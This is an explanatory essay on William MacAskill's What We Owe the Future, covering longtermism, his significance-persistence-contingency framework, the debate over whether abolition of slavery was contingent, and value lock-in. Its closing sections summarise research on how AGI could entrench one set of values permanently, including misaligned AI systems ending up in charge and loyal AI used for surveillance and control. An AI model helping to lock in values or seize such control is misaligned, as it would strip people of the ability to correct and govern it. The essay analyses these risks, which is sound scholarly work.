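# Moral and political change in William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

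## What does the book argue, and why do values matter to it?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford when the book appeared, and he had helped to start effective altruism, a research field and social movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to help others as much as possible with their time and money. According to his website, the organisations he cofounded include Giving What We Can (2009), 80,000 Hours (2011) and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford (2017). He used to think that effective altruism meant concentrating on the global poor, but others eventually persuaded him of longtermism. He wrote the book for the general public rather than for philosophers,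 which affects how much argument it should contain.

Several of the book's chapters deal with threats such as engineered pandemics, great-power war and the collapse of civilisation. In chapters 3 and 4, which are about moral values, MacAskill argues that the values guiding a society depend partly on chance and effort, and that one set of values could become permanent. He spends so long on the history of moral opinion in a book about the next million years because of how he thinks people can affect the far future.

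### The case for longtermism

MacAskill bases his argument on three premises, which he calls simple and not particularly controversial (p. 9 of the British edition): future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better.

To support the premise that future people count, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. The wrong is the same whether a child cuts herself on the pieces next week or in a hundred years. He adapted the case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), according to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*. His argument requires only that future people matter significantly, not that everyone receive equal weight in every decision. People may still care more for their families, and may owe something extra to contemporaries who have benefited them.

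If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years, and the population stays at its present size, eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. The figure could be far higher, because the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. It could also be far lower if people bring about their own extinction.

In the sceptical review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023), a philosopher who works on wellbeing, objects that the conclusion does not follow. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The logical point is right. The size of the future makes the two cases less alike than the parody suggests, but size alone does not make something a priority. We also need to compare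 how much good a given effort would do for future people and for people now, and Plant complains that the book does not make this comparison.

MacAskill had attempted the comparison elsewhere, in defence of strong longtermism, the bolder view that influencing the long-term future is *the* key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state one version of it as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and its far-future benefits are much larger than its near-future ones. "Far future" here means everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from now. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They argue that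 some spending on the far future has an expected benefit many times greater.

*What We Owe the Future* relies only on the weaker view, that the far future deserves much more attention than it gets. A reader can accept this and still reject strong longtermism, the claim that the far future outweighs everything else, so an objection to strong longtermism is not necessarily an objection to the book.

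### Survival and trajectory

MacAskill distinguishes two ways of improving the future. One is to ensure that civilisation survives, by preventing extinction or permanent collapse. The other is to bring about a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is rather than whether humanity survives. The review in City Journal pictures civilisation as a line on a graph, where survival affects the line's length and trajectory its height. The philosopher Toby Ord later made that picture exact in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, which defines the value of the future as the area under a curve and the value of a trajectory change as the area between two curves.

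A change in values is mainly a change in trajectory. It alters how people treat one another and what they do with their wealth and technology, even if it doesn't alter how many people will ever live. According to MacAskill's opening chapter, about three in four people in the late eighteenth century lived under some form of forced labour, including serfdom and slavery, while fewer than one in a hundred do today. However good its medicine, a world that had grown richer but kept those arrangements would have been much worse than ours.

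The distinction also affects which moral assumptions the argument needs. Many philosophers accept the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. If they are right, ensuring survival loses much of its value. MacAskill rejects the intuition in chapter 8 and holds, roughly, that more good lives make the world better. Trajectory change depends less on that view, because its main concern is how well people live in a future that will have people anyway.

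A natural doubt about this is what Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee, so perhaps the expected difference anyone makes to the world shrinks towards nothing after a century or two. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition in which the world, once there, is expected to remain for an extremely long time. If there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world has not yet settled into either, then an action that shifts the odds between them has an effect that does not wash out.

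Extinction is the plainest example, since humanity would not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also use artificial superintelligence as an example in which humanity survives. An authoritarian leader who acquired it before anyone else might use it to entrench an ideology for as long as civilisation lasts. The wider question of which values the world converges on appears only in a footnote to their paper, but it is central to the book.

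MacAskill has since gone further in the same direction. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, multiplied by how good the future will be, in expectation, if we avoid that loss. The paper concludes that work on the quality of the future is comparable in priority to work on survival.

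### Significance, persistence and contingency

In chapter 2, MacAskill introduces a framework for comparing long-run effects. It has three factors, each of which applies to a state of affairs that an event or action brings about.

Significance is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it would not have come about without the action or event in question. MacAskill gives the example of the glyptodont, a large armoured mammal that died out about 12,000 years ago. Its absence is extremely persistent, but he guesses that it is not very contingent, because if one band of hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, another would probably have killed them later. *Jane Eyre* is extremely contingent, because nobody else would ever have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

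The long-run value of the event is the product of the three:

value = significance × persistence × contingency

In an invented example, a parliament passes a law that makes the world better by 2 units a year and stays in force for 1,000 years. Without the campaign that won it, a parliament would have passed the same law 300 years later, and it would have lapsed on the same date. The campaign therefore accounts for 300 of the 1,000 years, which gives a contingency of 0.3. Its value is 2 × 1,000 × 0.3, or 600 units, the same as 2 units a year for 300 years.

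Changing one assumption at a time brings out what drives the result.

| Case | Significance (per year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same law would have come 300 years later | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 600 |
| Same law would never have come | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Law lasts a million years, but would have come 300 years later | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 600 |

The last row matters most for MacAskill's argument. Making the law last a thousand times longer adds nothing to the value of the campaign, because the law would have been in force during all the extra years anyway. A reformer who only speeds up an improvement that was already coming does a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of good, but does not change the course of the next million years. Changing that course requires an improvement that is both very persistent and very contingent. Plant uses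 this point to challenge the book's main historical case, the abolition of slavery, and doubts that any example in the book meets all three of MacAskill's criteria.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give the formal version. Let *V* be the total value that some feature of the world contributes, given the event, and let *T* be how long the feature lasts. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences that the event makes to each, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Then:

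- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

Multiplying these together cancels everything except Δ*V*, the change in value. The formula is therefore true by definition and provides no evidence about any actual event, but it breaks one very large guess into three smaller ones. MacAskill and colleagues call it a useful heuristic, and they think that even rough estimates can be informative when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

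Significance in this version is an average over only the extra time that the event adds. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would be present in periods 2 and 3, and with the event it is present in all four. Persistence is then 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. The product is 9. Using the average over all four periods, 3.75, as the significance would give 7.5, which is too low. MacAskill and colleagues therefore sketch an alternative in which significance is that overall average and contingency is the share of the total value, not of the time, that depends on the event. Contingency is then 9/15, and the product is again 9. The two versions give the same significance and contingency whenever the feature contributes a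 constant amount per unit of time, as the invented law does.

Campaigners do not know what would have happened without them, so the technical paper also gives a version for uncertainty, which replaces value and duration with their expected values. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of a 1,000-year law from 40 to 50 per cent, and that the law will never pass if it fails now. Its expected duration rises from 400 years to 500. Contingency is 100/500, or 0.2, and at 2 units a year the campaign is worth 2 × 500 × 0.2, or 200 units. That is a tenth of the law's value, which matches the 10-point rise in its chance of passing.

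The framework leaves out whether anyone could have known the direction of the effect in advance. A change can be lasting and contingent and still turn out badly for reasons that nobody foresaw. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a later essay from Forethought, a research organisation that MacAskill cofounded, makes predictability an explicit condition. To escape the washing-out objection, an effect must depend on the path that history takes, last about as long as extinction would, and *predictably* influence the expected value of the future.

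### Molten glass

The framework applies to any period, but MacAskill believes the present is an unusually good time to use it. To explain why, he compares history to molten glass (p. 6). People can blow the glass into many shapes while it is hot, but the shape becomes much harder to change once it cools. It may set into something beautiful or deformed, or it may shatter. This is the persistent-state argument in popular form, in which the world has not yet settled into a lasting state and more than one is still possible.

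MacAskill uses "plasticity" to describe a period when people can still change a society's values fairly easily. He thinks history often shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" (p. 43). His example is the United States Constitution. Delegates wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years, but only once in the half-century before the book appeared. The example is vivid, but it favors his case because the Constitution's own rules make amendment difficult, and no such rules protect a society's moral opinions.

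In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) separates three contentious claims in this part of the book: that society is relatively plastic at present, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from plasticity to rigidity. Each claim needs its own support. For the first, MacAskill points to the pace of modern change and the spread of ideas across the world in minutes. He adds that this pace cannot last. If the world economy grew at 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years, it would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. This arithmetic makes a good case that growth must slow, but it does not show that values will then become rigid, since moral opinion could keep shifting in a stagnant economy.

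In the book, MacAskill writes that few people who ever live will have as much power as we do to influence the future for the better. This fits poorly with an earlier paper, in which he argued that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential over the rest of history. An era could be more malleable than most without being the decisive one, but the book's claim about our power goes further than that. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) replies to the earlier paper, finding its definition of influence ambiguous and criticising its arguments, so the book's position may be the better one.

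Even if MacAskill is right about the present, it might be wiser to save resources for later generations, who will probably know more and have stronger technology. *Visualizations of the significance—persistence—contingency framework*, a reader's essay from 2022, sets out this argument and the reply that the chance may be gone by then. If some technology has already fixed the world's values, later generations' greater knowledge will be of little use.

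The argument needs a historical claim, which MacAskill makes in chapter 3, and a forecast, which he makes in chapter 4. The historical claim is that moral change is contingent. He uses the abolition of slavery to suggest that moral changes which now look inevitable might have come much later, or not at all, without the people who worked for them. The forecast concerns value lock-in, an event that causes one value system, or set of value systems, to persist for an extremely long time. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, could bring it about. If he is wrong about contingency, values may well become permanent, but campaigning for better ones will have made little difference to which values those are. The abolitionists may still have changed the world for centuries if he is wrong about persistence, but later generations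 can undo what they achieved.

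## Would slavery have ended without the abolitionist movement?

Slavery was legal and ordinary in much of the world for most of recorded history, and the argument of chapter 3 depends on that fact. Greeks, Romans and Vikings kept slaves. Chinese rulers tried several times to end slavery, but it came back under new dynasties. Enslaved people fought it wherever it existed, but people who benefited from it hardly ever organised to destroy it. MacAskill asks why such a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early nineteenth century and in no earlier slave society. He takes the question from Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University whose *Moral Capital* (2006) is his main source on the subject.

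The British campaign took about fifty years. Activists in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807. Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, that many campaigners expected slavery itself to decline once the supply of captives stopped. It didn't, and in 1833 Parliament finally passed the Slavery Abolition Act, which turned most of the enslaved people in the empire into bound "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid slaveowners £20 million, equal to 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people the act freed. It borrowed £15 million of the compensation, which taxpayers finished repaying in 2015.

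### The Quakers and Benjamin Lay

Part of MacAskill's answer is the Quakers, a small Protestant denomination. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown explained why they were suited to opposing slavery. They were pacifists, and slavery depends on violence. They had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, so members who thought slaveholding was un-Quaker could keep saying so for decades. Slavery was also easier to attack in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where enslaved people usually made up 5 to 10 per cent of the population and did work that poor whites also did, so opposing it didn't mean attacking the whole social order. Barbados, the first major English sugar colony, also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but the few who opposed slavery there had no success. The same faith produced no movement in a different economy, which is a reason to doubt that moral insight alone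 explains abolition.

MacAskill is most interested in the Quaker Benjamin Lay, an Englishman with dwarfism who saw slavery in Barbados and then spent twenty-seven years in Pennsylvania haranguing Philadelphia's Quakers about it. At their yearly meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice and spattered nearby slaveholders with the fake blood. *Celebrating Benjamin Lay died on this day 265 years ago*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that several communities expelled him. MacAskill sees him as the model of a moral entrepreneur, someone who thinks hard about morality, acts on it and spreads new moral views despite ridicule. Abolitionist Quakers later kept prints of Lay in their homes, and MacAskill has one next to his monitor.

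Lay's own influence is harder to establish. When 80,000 Hours pressed Brown for the individuals who mattered, he named Anthony Benezet and Thomas Clarkson. Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, used pamphlets to spread the Quakers' internal argument about slavery around the colonies and England. Clarkson was the first person to think there should be a national public movement against the slave trade, and he worked on little else until 1807. Brown also describes him as a man of twenty-three or twenty-four who wanted to make his name. Brown thinks every abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as slavery did. MacAskill's idea of a moral entrepreneur fits Lay better than it fits the abolitionists who succeeded.

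*What We Owe the Past*, a hostile essay in the journal Logos, points out that Marcus Rediker's biography of Benjamin Lay, MacAskill's source for the story, presents Lay's abolitionism as one part of a wider revolt against the values of the marketplace. MacAskill leaves that out. The omission doesn't affect his claim that Lay was stubborn and early, but it makes Lay look more like a single-issue campaigner than he was.

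MacAskill also offers the abolitionists as an example for longtermists. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy sees some sense in this, since abolitionists had to make Britons care about suffering an ocean away and longtermists have to make people care about lives centuries away. But in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, he finds that MacAskill explicitly draws only a motivational lesson, to keep promoting an unpopular idea. He wonders whether recent research on the movement's varied Black and white activists would have yielded tactical lessons as well. The comparison is also limited because victims of slavery could speak for themselves, while future people cannot. On the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* episode, Brown calls the narrative published by Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, crucial to the early movement.

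### Did slavery die of economic causes?

The best-known rival explanation comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were no longer profitable and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. He was challenging a self-congratulatory national story, which he joked was written as though the British had invented slavery for the pleasure of abolishing it.

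MacAskill rejects the economic explanation, drawing on Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977), which argues that Britain ended a thriving business. Before abolition, British colonies grew more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Traders took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. When slavery ended, the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half. Britain also spent almost 2 per cent of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867 on suppressing the slave trade, which would be hard to explain if the trade was already dying. MacAskill consulted five leading historians of abolition, including Drescher, and they broadly agreed that few specialists still hold the economic explanation.

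MacAskill doubts that machines would have ended slavery later. Mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and slaveowners have also used people as servants, craftsmen and clerks, and for sex, uses that industrialisation did not threaten.

This evidence is convincing against the idea that slavery was already failing in 1807, but less convincing against any link between capitalism and abolition. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, but his claim about the rise of free-market ideology lasted longer. Brown told 80,000 Hours that it is still unsettled how the Industrial Revolution and abolition were connected.

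The Logos essay goes further and calls MacAskill's account of Williams a strawman. It also accuses him of citing the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his findings as consistent with a strong version of the Williams thesis. But Williams made two separable claims, first that slavery helped to finance industrialisation and second that industrial capitalists then destroyed slavery. Blackburn's *The Making of New World Slavery* is about how the system arose, and a historian can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

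The strongest recent evidence comes from Figueroa and Fouka's *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023). They collected about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and compared 9,134 parishes. Because a town's politics might have affected its industry, they estimated industrial growth from underground coal and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, both of which predated the campaign. As British industry expanded, parishes with these advantages petitioned more. On a surviving petition from Manchester in 1806, manufacturers were the largest occupational group and signed earlier than the others. In the parliamentary votes of 1833, MPs with industrial interests were more likely to support low compensation for slave owners and better conditions for formerly enslaved apprentices.

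The manufacturers in Parliament had little to lose from abolition. Only one had a link to plantations, compared with 30 per cent of MPs with merchant interests. But money does not explain the whole pattern. Only 7 per cent of titled MPs had such links, yet as a group they were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than the merchants. Figueroa and Fouka therefore looked at MPs' speeches and found that manufacturers talked more about harm and fairness than other members did, both on slavery and on other subjects. They found no sign that MPs' views on free trade or stakes in textiles drove the votes.

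On this account, Williams was right to look for a connection but wrong about the mechanism. This complicates MacAskill's argument, because British industry would have grown even without Thomas Clarkson. If that growth kept enlarging a class of people with liberal values and no stake in slavery, a later campaign would have found supporters. But the petitions come from a campaign that Quakers had already started, so they don't show whether manufacturers would ever have started one.

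### What the American Revolution changed

Brown's own explanation begins with the point that people can think something is wrong and still do nothing about it. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he does a lot, even though he knows the ethical objections and regards them as more or less unanswerable. Eighteenth-century Britons could likewise see clearly that slavery was wrong and not act against it. Even the theory of natural rights had existed for centuries without producing an antislavery movement.

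Slavery then became a point of argument in the American colonists' quarrel with Parliament. The colonists appealed to natural rights, because an appeal to British rights led back to the sovereignty of Parliament. Benezet and other Quakers asked why those rights did not extend to enslaved Africans. British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and the colonists retorted that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither the colonists nor these writers were proposing to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as a wrong for which someone was to blame. If taking part in it was shameful, opposing it was a way to look virtuous. That reputation became valuable after Britain lost the war, when its elite spent several years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire. Brown remarks that signing a petition in Nottingham also required almost no sacrifice.

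American independence also took the North American planters out of imperial politics, so the abolitionists faced a smaller proslavery lobby in London.

Brown told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, but that the end of slavery was very unlikely given how the world stood in the eighteenth century. He thinks the most improbable part was that a movement arose at all. Once a movement existed and every generation was contesting slavery, he thinks legislation against it became far more likely. He sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the early twentieth century without abolition. In the Asterisk interview he says "well into the 20th century", and adds that he is denying only that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable, not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still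 have had an antislavery movement, but in a different form.

So Brown, MacAskill's main authority, supports him on the origins of the movement but is more cautious about the present day. Wyman-McCarthy notices that Brown also stresses the peculiarity of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the activists' choices. The difference matters to anyone hoping to imitate the activists, since a Clarkson born forty years earlier might have achieved very little.

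### Revolt and war

MacAskill says (p. 49) that a full history of abolition would need its own book, covering the countless acts of resistance by enslaved people and the campaigns of formerly enslaved people such as Frederick Douglass and Harriet Tubman. He tells "just one part of this narrative", the part that seems unexpected.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, quotes that warning and is unimpressed. The book doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, leaders of the revolution that turned the French colony of Saint-Domingue into Haiti. It doesn't mention Abraham Lincoln or the militant abolitionist John Brown either, and Schliesser can't recall a reference to the American Civil War. He complains that MacAskill credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and the buying out of slaveowners. This is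 slightly unfair, because the chapter reports the £20 million, though mainly as proof of what abolition cost, and says that the Jamaican rebellion of 1831–32 helped to convince MPs that slavery endangered the colonies. But Schliesser is right that the book discusses revolts chiefly for their effect on opinion in Europe.

MacAskill's selection is reasonable for the question he starts with. If enslaved people resisted in every slave society, resistance alone can't explain why slavery fell when it did. But he then asks whether slavery might still exist today without the abolitionist movement, and for that question every route to abolition counts, including those, like resistance, that need no explaining.

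The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives resistance a larger role in changing opinion itself. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that powerful people reason about morality with a bias in their own favour, and that argument alone rarely corrects it. Her example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women immediately but would have made most slaves wait decades for theirs. American slaveowners wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than northern wage workers, but people kept escaping to the north, and no free workers went south asking to be slaves. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath account of one of her lectures, describes John Newton, a devout man who had no scruples about the slave trade and looked back on his part in it with horror only after abolitionists had begun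 to challenge it.

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) extends the argument to the period after emancipation. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each experimented with free labour, and freed people's disputes over its terms shaped what others understood freedom to mean. If she is right, MacAskill finds it puzzling that people who benefited from slavery turned against it partly because he has set aside some of what changed their minds. But slavery did end in all the places she studies, so they can't show that resistance would have been enough without allies in power.

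### What would have happened otherwise?

The chapter combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that slavery could easily have ended at another time. A stronger claim is that its end depended on the abolitionist movement in particular. The strongest is that without the movement, slavery could have lasted until now or longer. The dates help to distinguish these claims.

| Place | Legal end of slavery | Route |
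|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | From 1780 | Gradual emancipation law |
| Massachusetts | 1783 | Court rulings |
| Saint-Domingue (Haiti) | 1793; independence in 1804 | Revolt by enslaved people |
| Other French colonies | 1794, reversed in 1802; finally 1848 | Government decrees |
| Most British colonies | 1833–38 | Act of Parliament, with compensation for owners |
| United States | 1865 | Civil war and constitutional amendment |
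| Ethiopia | 1942 | Government decree |
| Saudi Arabia and Yemen | 1962 | Government decrees |
| Mauritania | 1980 | Government decree |

The timing of abolition depended on political luck, and a run of bad luck could have delayed it by several decades. The ministry that ended the British slave trade came to office for unrelated reasons after William Pitt died, and lasted about a year. The Reform Act of 1832 had nothing to do with slavery either, but it produced the Parliament that voted for emancipation. In 1824 Fowell Buxton, a leading abolitionist, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

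The answer depends on what "this movement" includes. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts acted against slavery before the London society existed, so they did not need the British campaign. But the same Quaker network and the American Revolution lay behind both their actions and that campaign, so they are poor evidence that abolition could have happened independently. Brown thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution, but slavery was marginal to its economy, so we can infer little from it about Jamaica or South Carolina.

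The French case mostly supports MacAskill's argument. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson, and Napoleon reversed the abolition of 1794, which MacAskill calls half-hearted, within eight years. But the 1794 abolition also confirmed a freedom that French commissioners in Saint-Domingue had proclaimed the year before, when they needed the insurgents as soldiers, so it owed as much to events in Haiti as to French philosophy.

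Haiti is the hardest case for MacAskill. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, but Haiti surely did. British troops invaded Saint-Domingue in 1793 and tried to keep slavery going. The colony was the richest slave colony in the Americas, the kind of place where owners never gave up slavery by choice. But no other slave revolt overthrew a whole colony, and this one succeeded while the French state was in upheaval. MacAskill, following Brown, adds that the revolt linked abolition with bloodshed in French minds and so made the cause harder in France. Haiti shows that slavery could end without a British campaign, but not how often that would have happened.

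In its summary of the Brown interview, 80,000 Hours argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements across history, but we find only one. This is a fair point about the centuries before 1750. It is much weaker after 1807, because Britain was pressing other governments to follow, and we can't tell what countries that gave up slavery under pressure would have done alone. MacAskill admits that we have no independent reruns of history.

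MacAskill concludes that, whichever historian is right, slavery ended through the actions of thinkers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists and rebels. That is true, but it doesn't show that abolition was contingent. An outcome can depend entirely on human effort and still be close to certain, if enough different people would have made the effort.

MacAskill says only that slavery *could* have lasted to the present. He told the journalist Ezra Klein, in a passage that *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes, that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent. This possibility is hard to dismiss, because Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers and Saudi Arabia still had thousands of slaves in 1962. Brown thinks it wishful to suppose that a modern service economy would have had no use for slaves.

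However, the fact that slavery could have survived without the British campaign doesn't mean it probably would have. There would still have been two more centuries of revolts, wars, industrial growth and widening electorates, and the chapter gives little reason to expect slavery to survive all of them. Slavery's long earlier history is a weak guide to what would have happened under those conditions, and Schliesser notes that many cultures did without slavery altogether. It seems quite plausible that slavery would still be legal in some countries today, but much less likely that it would be legal across most of the world.

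Even if slavery would have lasted centuries longer without the abolitionist movement, that may not be enough to support MacAskill's longtermist case. In her Asterisk review, also titled *What We Owe the Future*, Kelsey Piper argues that abolition is hard to count as a longtermist achievement on his own terms. It was a humanitarian triumph, justified mostly by its benefits to the people then enslaved and to their children and grandchildren.

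Over a million years, a delay in abolition matters much only if something makes values permanent before later reformers arrive. If, without Clarkson's campaign, slavery had still been legal in 2033, two hundred years after the act of 1833, and some technology had then made the values of the day permanent, the campaign would have made a difference for as long as civilisation lasts. Piper's review treats such lock-in as the main reason for a longtermist to work on values, but evidence about the eighteenth century cannot show that lock-in is coming.

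## How could one set of values become permanent, and what does the book propose?

MacAskill opens chapter 4 with an example from ancient China of values becoming entrenched without the help of machines. For more than two centuries before 221 BC, rival states fought over China while thinkers competed for their rulers' attention. Historians call the period the Hundred Schools of Thought, though there were far fewer than a hundred, and *What We Owe the Future* concentrates on four. Confucians taught self-cultivation, ritual and loyalty to family and ruler. Under their legal principles, it was a serious crime for a son to beat his father but not for a father to beat his son. Legalists considered people selfish by nature and wanted heavy punishments, a rich government and a strong army. Daoists thought rigid social norms were foolish and preferred spontaneous, noncoercive action. Mohists believed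 in caring for everyone impartially and condemned luxury and nepotism, and some of them formed militias to defend weak cities.

The state of Qin, whose rulers had taken advice from Legalists, conquered the other states in 221 BC and tried to end the debate by force. Its officials burned books and executed scholars, but the dynasty collapsed after about fifteen years. In the end notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill rejects the familiar story that the Qin wiped out Confucian influence altogether.

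The next dynasty, the Han, didn't favour Confucians at first either. Its early court mixed Daoist beliefs with Legalist policies. According to an old Chinese history, a Confucian who insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager had to fight a boar in a pigpen. Emperor Wu is traditionally credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine, but MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai, who found that Wu employed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Twelve reached leading positions under Emperor Xuan, who reigned for half as long in the first century BC. Confucianism then dominated Chinese government for most of the period until the early twentieth century. MacAskill thinks that by the Song dynasty, which began in 960, ideological change was still possible but much more difficult.

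The rise of Confucianism fits MacAskill's pattern, in which values are easy to change at first and hard to change later. It also suggests that the outcome depended partly on luck, since two other schools won power before the Confucians did. But the values that lasted were a blend, because Han Confucians borrowed from their rivals, and even this blend eventually lost its hold on the state. Two thousand years is also very short compared with the million years ahead that interest MacAskill.

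An earlier draft of MacAskill's book included more evidence of this kind, from research that traces modern attitudes and incomes to events centuries ago, including the slave trade. After other scholars criticised the research's methods, he commissioned a review of the key papers and cut the material. He kept survey evidence, which he calls suggestive but not conclusive, that countries with a Confucian heritage still have distinctive values.

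### Why people entrench their values

Values are harder to change than technology because people use the values they already have to judge whether a change would be an improvement. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had found roughly no plausible examples of technological lock-in. Even if the QWERTY keyboard were inefficient, someone who expected to type for a million years would switch. But a sincere believer would see the victory of a rival creed as a disaster worth preventing. Even Mozi, the founder of Mohism, wanted an emperor to unify moral standards, so that everyone would think right whatever their superiors thought right.

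One set of values has usually prevailed through conquest, and MacAskill thinks this may well be the most likely way in future. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Conquest can also work slowly. Muslim armies reached Afghanistan in the seventh century, but Islam became dominant in the main cities only around 900, and some remote regions kept their own religions until the nineteenth century. A culture can also spread by attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment or having more children. MacAskill stresses that none of these advantages makes a culture's values better.

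But most attempts at permanence have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list the usual reasons in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023): foreigners invade, leaders die, new technologies favour new ways of life, and soldiers or subjects rebel. They argue that AGI could remove all of these threats. MacAskill relied on a 2022 version of their paper.

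### How AGI could make values last

MacAskill suggests that people could make their values last by building AGI agents that share their goals, writing a goal directly into an AGI, or copying their own minds into computers. Software can outlive any particular machine, so none of these agents would have to die.

Finnveden and colleagues first consider how values could be stored. Writing preserves some of what people thought, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma they never considered. A stored mind, whether artificial or copied from a person, could answer such questions. Engineers could protect the record by keeping several copies and regularly restoring them to whatever the majority contain. As an invented example, suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in 10,000,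 and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they have to be far enough apart that one accident won't hit them all.

An institution must then keep acting on the stored values, which is harder. Its builders would need to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a relatively easy version of the problem would be enough, because the systems need only match human ability and an institution with no serious competitors could run slow and expensive checks on them. They expect that if people deploy AGI widely without solving the problem, misaligned AI systems will end up in charge and ordinary politics will not return.

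Even an aligned system might drift, because learning about the world could change its goals as well as its beliefs. The institution could therefore start an unaltered copy of the original system whenever a hard question arose. It could also give several copies the relevant facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. If an argument kept causing the copies to drift, the institution could avoid that argument, or even stop doing philosophy altogether.

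The last requirement is protection. An institution that already dominated the world could spread everything it needed across the planet, with power supplies that would work even if the sun were blocked. It could use loyal AI systems as soldiers and officials, so a mutiny or strike would not threaten it. It could also afford to watch everyone else, since hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, and the authors expect the price to fall.

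They are confident about storage and protection but less confident about drift, because they can't rule out every way a system's goals might change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Setting aside an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last even a trillion years.

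These are claims about what people could do with AGI, not what they probably will do. The authors acknowledge it's possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution that even its founders could never change. They also acknowledge that careful moral reflection might lead every society to similar conclusions, in which case only societies that refused to reflect could keep different values.

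In 2022, MacAskill put the chance of AGI within fifty years at no less than 10 per cent (p. 91). That minimum was cautious, since one of the forecasts he used, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the chance at 50 per cent by about 2050. By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to outperform people at almost every task within a few years. Earlier AGI would make the question more urgent, but these forecasts don't show that anyone will use AGI to make one set of values permanent.

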